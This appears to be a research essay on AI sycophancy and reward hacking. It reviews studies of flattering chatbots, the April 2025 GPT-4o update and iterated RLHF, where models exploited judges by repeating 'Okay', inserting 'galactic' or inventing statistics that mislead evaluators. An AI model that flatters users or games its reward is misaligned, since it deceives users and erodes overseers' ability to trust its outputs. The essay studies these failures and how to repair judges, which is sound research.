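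Batista and Griffiths explain how this could happen to a perfectly rational person. Let $d_0$ be the first piece of evidence and $p(h \mid d_0)$ the person's belief in each possible rule $h$ after seeing it. The person picks a guess $h^*$ according to these beliefs and tells the chatbot. A neutral source would draw the next example $d_1$ from the true rule. A sycophantic one draws it from the guess, with probability $p(d_1 \mid h^*)$, and the person takes it for independent evidence. Averaged over all the guesses and examples that could arise,

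$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\big] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

A person who keeps receiving examples drawn from one guess becomes ever surer of it, but a large group of such people would on average be no closer to the truth than before. Mistakenly believing that the examples come from the world is enough to cause this, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

In this experiment, exposure made people more susceptible, at least over three rounds. The mechanism is a serious problem for the argument that audiences adapt, which depends on repeated exposure teaching people about a tactic. If the tactic is to choose evidence that agrees with them, each exposure looks like another reason to trust the evidence. However, a puzzle with little at stake may differ from beliefs that people care about, and anyone who tested their guess elsewhere would soon find the error.

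### Days and weeks of conversation

We can infer little about months of use from three rounds. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest controlled comparison of flattery among these studies, which lasted three weeks. The experiment randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. The fourth used no assigned AI.

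Participants with the affirming AI felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. This feeling started higher than in the neutral group and rose faster, whereas it should have gradually declined if people tired of flattery. Their mood after the conversations and their certainty in their views stayed level or declined slightly. Judging by these reactions, they remained susceptible to flattery. They also became less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

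In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the affirming AI, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say its advice was the most objective. Some people evidently value disagreement, but training on the majority's choices would still favour affirmation.

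Trust can also grow without deliberate flattery. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. They felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more competent and said they were readier to take its advice, whether or not it used personal information about them.

At first, personalization made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much may feel intrusive. By the fifth day the gap had narrowed considerably, so any initial wariness faded with exposure, and people became more susceptible as measured by their willingness to take advice.

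That rise may have been justified. The study did not test whether the advice was good, and someone who finds a chatbot useful for several days has some reason to trust it more. The analysis also excludes the roughly one in ten participants who did not finish. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, the averages overstate how much trust grew, just as clicks per active user can hide the loss of users.

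A data set from Italy could help answer the question more directly. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,080 conversations from 770 adults, who each argued with the same AI model about the same subject once a week for four weeks. After each session, people said how much it had changed their opinion. The paper describes and releases the data but does not report whether people became harder to persuade, so it is not yet evidence for or against adaptation.

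One small study claims that repeated manipulation leaves people more vulnerable. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, gave 120 people twelve tasks with a mixture of manipulative and neutral AI responses, and measured the effects again after a day and a week. People returned to their earlier behaviour 28% more slowly after three or more manipulative interactions.

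This evidence is weak. Asif and colleagues give no statistical test for the 28% figure and describe no comparison group that met less manipulation. Every participant completed twelve tasks, and it is unclear who counted as having had fewer than three manipulative interactions. The paper also gives two values, 0.71 and 0.90, for what appears to be the same correlation between the strength of manipulation and people's vulnerability to it. One may be an error or come from a different calculation, but the paper does not explain the difference.

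### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of people rejecting AI flattery began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o. The release finished the next day, and users soon shared examples of the model praising plainly bad ideas. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

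OpenAI's automated tests and small A/B test had both looked good, and the company gave these results more weight than its expert testers' doubts. None of its launch checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The ratings and the public reaction may have differed because of who was judging. A user who clicks thumbs-up has just been complimented and is busy with their own task, like a customer flattered by a salesperson. An observer reading a stranger's conversation on social media has attention to spare and is not the one being complimented, and the pattern becomes obvious across a collection of such conversations. Users could also compare the model with the version they had used a few days earlier.

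A few hundred users with striking examples can alert millions to a tactic on social media, but an average rating hardly moves unless many people rate differently. The episode therefore shows that the public can spot a sudden, extreme tactic within days, but not that users had begun to rate flattery lower, as they would have to for training on their ratings to discourage it.

People seem to accept milder flattery. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with users' stated views about language research 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. People rated this version highly. If a company increased flattery slowly, users might never notice a contrast like the one they noticed in April 2025.

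### Helping evaluators to judge

Rather than just wait for evaluators to adapt, developers can warn or train them, show them the right answers after they judge, or give them a second AI that argues against the first.

Warnings can make people somewhat harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies in which 3,208 people discussed politics with an AI that was trying to persuade them. Some had first read a short notice that such systems can be told to persuade and may give biased or selective information. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the role of a language model in training were then less likely to be persuaded by an AI in realistic scenarios, but the study leaves open how long this protection lasts. Greater resistance to persuasion also does not necessarily mean better judgment.

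Showing raters the right answers has better support. Seeing the right answers made students in Jones and colleagues' study wary of bad advisers, and it also helped readers learn to spot AI-written text. Developers could mix questions with known answers into raters' work and show the right answer after each one.

However, where a developer already knows the right answers, it can train the model on them directly, as Wen and colleagues did in their comparison. Feedback for raters is worth giving only if what they learn on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them. A rater who has caught several invented statistics might start to check statistics everywhere. But learning to spot a bad argument about a story may not help much in judging medical advice, and none of these experiments tested whether such skills carry over.

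In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's tricks, so the rater need not have learned to spot them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using factual claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views of the disease, and half were sceptical of those views. Each judge first said whether a claim was true, then heard three rounds of argument and could ask questions. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time.

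| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| A single AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The single adviser changed minds in both directions. When it argued correctly against judges who were wrong, 74.7% ended up with the right answer. When it argued falsely against judges who were right, only 49.3% kept the right answer. The judges showed some discernment, since correct arguments persuaded them more often than false ones. Debate misled judges with mainstream views much less often, with 8.6% of their sessions moving from right to wrong, compared with 22.9% with the single adviser. For the sceptical judges, debate's advantage in final accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant.

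This is the most promising result for human evaluation, because debate raised accuracy where a single adviser slightly lowered it. But the second AI did much of the work of recognizing bad arguments, so the result is weak evidence about whether people adapt. Judges took part in 8.8 debates on average, and the overall figures do not separate their first debates from their last. The main results of the earlier debate studies that Rahman and colleagues built on also compare formats and do not track judges as they gain practice. It remains unclear whether judges would improve over many debates.

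Debate is also slow. A session takes about 11 minutes, while much of the feedback that companies collect takes a minute or less. The debaters in this experiment were ordinary models following instructions. They had not been trained to win over these judges, whereas Wen and colleagues trained their models to win evaluators' approval. Training both sides to win might make each better at exposing flaws in the other's arguments, but it might also teach both to produce arguments that sound good to a judge who has only 11 minutes.

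## Retraining the judge while the model trains

What evaluators learn affects a model in training only if they make new judgments and the reward model is retrained on them. Those judgments also need to cover the model's latest answers, because training changes what the model writes and the reward model ends up scoring answers unlike those it learned from. Wolf and colleagues cite evidence that reward models are poorly calibrated for high-scoring answers, which training makes more common.

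Retraining cannot remove every error in the score. Let $U$ be an answer's true quality, $V$ the evaluators' judgment of it and $R$ the reward model's score, all on the same scale. Then

$$R - U = (R - V) + (V - U).$$

Retraining can shrink $R - V$, the reward model's error in imitating the evaluators, but not $V - U$, the evaluators' own error, which shrinks only if they become more discerning. The argument that evaluators' learning will limit AI flattery holds only if both errors shrink.

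### Fixed and changing judges

The judge is whatever scores the model's outputs during training, such as a reward model or a language model using a checklist. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) distinguishes three processes that can exploit a judge's errors: selection against a fixed judge, training against a fixed judge, and co-adaptation, in which the judge changes too.

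In selection, a model writes several answers and the system returns the one that the judge scores highest. Neither the model nor the judge is trained, but the judge's errors still affect which answer is returned. Suppose 1% of the model's answers contain a trick that always makes the judge rank them top. The chance that the best of $n$ answers contains the trick is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 15% for 16 answers and 63% for 100.

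An optimizer training against a fixed judge repeatedly revises the model's weights or instructions, so a successful trick carries over to later answers. Wahi describes a production system in which one prompt revision raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used a fixed judge to train one model to reply to counselling patients and another to write short stories. They measured quality with separate benchmarks. In both cases the reward kept rising, while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story came to contain the word "galactic",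 whatever the prompt.

One "Okay" does no harm, but a person who read a thousand of them would probably tire of it. A reward model that scores each reply separately cannot detect the repetition. Baldo and colleagues therefore tried training on conversations in which the reward model could see the model's earlier replies, up to four in all. Quality still rose and then declined, because the reward model had never learned to penalize the repetition it could now see.

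### The iterated loop

Iterated RLHF is the standard way to bring new judgments into training. Each round has six steps:

1. The current model writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Evaluators pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers choose which judgments to learn from: the new ones, all those collected so far, or a sample.
4. They train a new reward model on these judgments, and may combine it with earlier reward models.
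5. They choose a starting point for the next model, such as the original model or the latest version.
6. They train the model from there to score highly, and use it to write the answers for the next round.

In the last step, the model maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model:

$$R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability. The penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is about $2.3\beta$.

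Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this loop, with 1,000 instructions in each. A 7-billion-parameter model stood in for the human raters. The model in training had 410 million parameters, and the reward models, which had to imitate the stand-in rater, had 70 or 160 million. The researchers set $\beta$ at only 0.0001, which left the model in training a lot of room to drift.

In the first round, training the model far from its starting point sent its true score below zero. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive at similar distances when the researchers restarted each round from the original model. The reward model's scores had moved closer to the rater's. But the gains faded after about three rounds, and a small gap between the two sets of scores remained after four rounds under every method they tried.

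Training the reward model on the judgments from every round worked best, partly because reward models improve with more data. Judgments of recent answers are also evidently more useful than the same number of judgments of old ones. A reward model trained only on the latest round's judgments did much better than the first one, even though it had no more data.

A better reward model did not always fix a model that had already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest version instead of returning to the original, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. This was partly because long training had made its answers less varied, which left fewer good alternatives to reinforce. If the same happens with flattery, evaluators who learn to dislike it could still have little effect unless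 developers return to an earlier model.

This study's most important limitation is that its simulated rater was correct by definition. The 7-billion-parameter model supplied both the judgments and the measure of true quality, so $V$ always equalled $U$. If that model overrated flattery, the study would have counted flattery as an improvement. The results show that a reward model can catch up with a sound judge, but the study didn't test a judge who can be fooled. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment made more errors after RLHF than before it. New judgments from such evaluators could be worse than the old ones, and a reward model that matched the new judgments perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

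### When the model's answers train its judge

Iterated RLHF also gives the model some influence over its judge, because the reward model learns from whatever the model writes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this as a game in which the model moves first and the reward model responds. A model that took the response into account would maximize an effective reward:

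$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) + \langle \bar g, I(x, y) \rangle$$

The first term is the current reward. In the second, $I(x, y)$ describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if the answer had slightly more weight in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that would most raise the average reward for the model's answers. The second term is therefore positive if giving this answer more weight would raise that average, and negative if it would lower it.

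A simplified version counts only how learning from an answer changes that answer's own score. The second term then becomes $-c\,(r - U)$, where $c$ is a positive number that measures how easily one example moves the score. If $c = 0.5$, a flattering answer with a reward of 8 and a true quality of 4 has an effective reward of $8 - 0.5 \times (8 - 4) = 6$. A plain answer with a reward and true quality of 7 still has an effective reward of 7, so training on the effective reward favours the plain answer, while ordinary training favours the flattering one. The idea resembles Google's subtraction of a blindness cost from an advertisement's immediate revenue.

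Standard iterated RLHF leaves the second term out. The model moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, which then make up much of the reward model's next training set. If the judgments are accurate, retraining should correct the error, but Gauthier and colleagues found that it is particularly likely to fail when the reward model is too simple to represent true quality. A likely reason is that such a reward model can fix one error only by making another, and its training set contains few of the better answers that the model has stopped writing. The model then exploits the new error, and its answers again shape the reward model.

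In one simulation, the researchers knew the best possible answer, so they could track how close the model came to it. Under standard training the model moved closer at first and then drifted away, but with their correction it reached the best answer. The reward model learned from only the 50 most recent answers, so forgetting may have contributed to the drift. That would fit Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping old judgments helps.

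The correction adds an estimate of the missing term to the reward. The exact term takes too much computation for a large model, and even the simplified term requires the true quality, which developers do not know. In practice, Gauthier and colleagues compare the current reward model with the previous one. If the latest retraining lowered an answer's score, the reward model had probably been overrating that answer and may still be overrating it, so the correction lowers the score further.

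The experiment tested the correction on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, over 500 rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt. Standard training reinforced the answer with the highest reward, while the corrected training reinforced the answer with the highest sum of reward and correction. Another small language model stood in for human judges. Afterwards, a larger model compared the results on 817 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark.

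| Version of the correction | Wins against standard training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consults the stand-in judge | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Compares successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The version that developers could use in practice had only a modest advantage, with nearly half the comparisons tied. The stronger version used the stand-in judge whenever it chose among answers, which standard training did not do, so some of its lead may come from the extra judgments.

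The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to any set of answers and that retraining comes close to it before the model changes again. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks may not have a single best fit. The benefit also depends on evaluators judging accurately. If they can be fooled, retraining moves the reward towards $V$ instead of $U$, and the simplified term becomes $-c\,(r - V)$. An invented statistic that the reward model scores at 5 and the evaluators would score at 9 then gets a bonus of 2, so a model trained to anticipate such evaluators would learn to mislead them sooner.

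### Judges updated during training

People cannot provide new judgments every few minutes throughout a training run, so recent research mostly updates judges that are themselves language models. Many of these judges score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "states the correct dose" or "admits uncertainty".

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvoRubrics* why a fixed rubric becomes less useful during training. As the model improves, most of its answers meet most of the criteria, so their scores become similar and provide little signal for further training. Superficial ways of meeting the criteria can then determine which answers score higher. In their method, one language model writes answers and another writes rubrics, and training updates both models at every step. The rubric writer earns a higher reward if its criteria distinguish between the answers, cover different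 qualities, help the model revise its answers and resemble rubrics written beforehand. Trained mainly on medical questions, the method outperformed both fixed rubrics and earlier kinds of changing rubrics.

Rewarding a rubric for separating answers is risky on its own, as *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) shows. Its measure of separation for a criterion that a share $v$ of the answers meet is

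$$v(1 - v).$$

The reward for separation is zero if every answer meets the criterion and highest if half of them do. But "cites a source" and "cites no source" always get the same value, although they favour opposite answers. So the researchers also test each rubric on sets of answers that already have a ranking, and reward it for reproducing that ranking. Removing the ranked answers lowered the judge's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 58.1% to 56.9%, while removing the reward for separation lowered it to 52.7%. The small effect of removing the rankings is encouraging, but it comes from a short training run, and a judge with no outside reference might drift further in a longer one.

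An 8-billion-parameter model trained with these rubrics had a win rate of 67.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. The same model reached 58.5% when trained with fixed rubrics from a far larger rubric writer and 50.6% with the best of the ordinary reward models. In a direct test of updating, after one round of training, a rubric writer updated on the new model's answers produced better results on all four writing benchmarks than the previous rubric writer did.

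The messaging app WeChat now uses a model trained this way to answer every query in its AI search feature, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In an A/B test against the previous model, people searched more, spent longer and showed more positive behaviour. These results only measure how people responded, though, and people may also search more when an answer has not helped them.

Other methods differ mainly in when they revise the criteria. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that the model has mastered, and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) focuses on prompts where the rubric no longer separates good answers from bad. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) draws new criteria from comparisons between answers and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a research assistant began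 answering questions with irrelevant computer code. The changing rubric gained a criterion against this, and the code became less common.

Baldo and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and subtract penalties that change. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for a bad habit among those with above-average rewards, and writes at most one new penalty. Another language model checks every later answer against the current list. An answer with reward $r$ that shows $m$ of the listed habits then scores

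$$r - 0.5\,m.$$

| Benchmark score at the end of training | Reward model alone | With changing penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The penalties removed some rare habits within a few steps, but more common ones became less frequent and persisted until the end. "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until a penalty specifically covered it, so the method corrects habits only after they appear.

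These AI judges can keep pace with a training run, which human evaluators could not do. But they learn what human evaluators have learned in the meantime only if someone supplies it, for example through newly ranked answers. Updating an AI judge therefore solves only part of the timing problem in premise 4 (that people learn at least as fast as the optimizer finds new tactics).

### Repair or displacement

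Repeatedly repairing the judge could plausibly make its score converge on what people want, or only shift the optimization pressure to whatever the judge still misses.

The best evidence for convergence comes from tasks with a reliable standard. *Cooper* (2025) trained models on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum. When *Cooper* updated the reward model alongside the model being trained, accuracy finished at 58.05%.

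*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with flawed, hand-written rewards. For example, a reward for average traffic speed can lead automated cars to block a motorway's entrance ramps. The method compares the resulting behaviour with that of a safer reference system, and mainly lowers the rewards that were too high. In simulated tasks, repeated repair needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the comparisons came from the true reward with some random noise, so this judge too was sound on average.

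Theory supports displacement. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider a model that divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities, of which the judge measures only some. They prove that the model puts too little effort into the unmeasured ones compared with the best possible division. Suppose there are three equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the judge's score accounts for 90% of what drives the model. (These figures are invented.)

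| Qualities the judge measures | Effort on each measured quality | Effort on each unmeasured quality | Total quality, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98% | 1% | 69% |
| Two | 49.8% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Three | 33.3% | – | 100% |

Both views are partly right in this example. Measuring a second quality raises the total considerably, but it halves the effort spent on the quality still unmeasured. If that quality is whether the statistics are real, a judge that gets better at assessing tone and structure could lead the model to invent more of them. The example gives every quality the same weight and holds total effort fixed, but a model that is also becoming more capable could improve on all three.

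Baldo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of displacement. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the better answer had none of the bad habits they had found in the counselling model. They retrained the reward model on these and its original 30,000 or so comparisons, then trained a new counselling model against it. Quality again rose and then fell, but most of the bad habits were different from those in the first run. In terms of the earlier model of changing tactics, little of what the judge had learned carried over to the new habits.

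However, the researchers made this repair only once, and they chose the better answer in each new comparison automatically, partly by its score from the old reward model. The new reward model could therefore inherit errors that were not on the list. Retraining raised its accuracy on test comparisons only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Wolf and colleagues collected new judgments for every round of their simulation and found that the gap narrowed over several rounds. Listing known faults may be a much weaker repair than having a sound judge look at new answers.

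Displacement also occurs outside language-model judging. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that closing each loophole discovered in simulated regulations did not lead to a stable set of rules.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), suggests that judges and models often end up with the same blind spots. One of the sources it cites for this is Wolf and colleagues, but the rater in their simulation had no blind spots by definition, so the simulation could not have shown this. The idea is still plausible for real evaluators. If they give a valid proof and a convincing fake the same score, retraining the judge on those scores will not teach it to tell the two apart.

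The two views make different predictions about what developers would see over many rounds:

| | If repair converges | If the pressure moves |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of exploit | Become rarer and less harmful | Keep appearing as old ones fade |
| Quality on an independent check | Rises along with approval | Levels off or falls while approval rises |
| Remaining faults | Show no strong pattern | Concentrate in what the judge cannot check |
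| A longer training run | Does less harm each round | Eventually exposes another weakness |

The evidence so far favors convergence when the judge is sound and the remaining problem is mostly the reward model's error in imitating it. Displacement is more likely when the judge misses something important, because retraining preserves the omission. Human evaluators of difficult answers are closer to the second case, although they may judge tone, repetition and obvious flattery well. Retraining could therefore remove the flattery that users complained about in April 2025 but leave invented evidence in place.

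None of these studies followed human evaluators through several rounds of retraining. Such an experiment would need questions whose answers the researchers know but the evaluators do not, as in Wen and colleagues' work, to measure the evaluators' errors separately from the reward model's.
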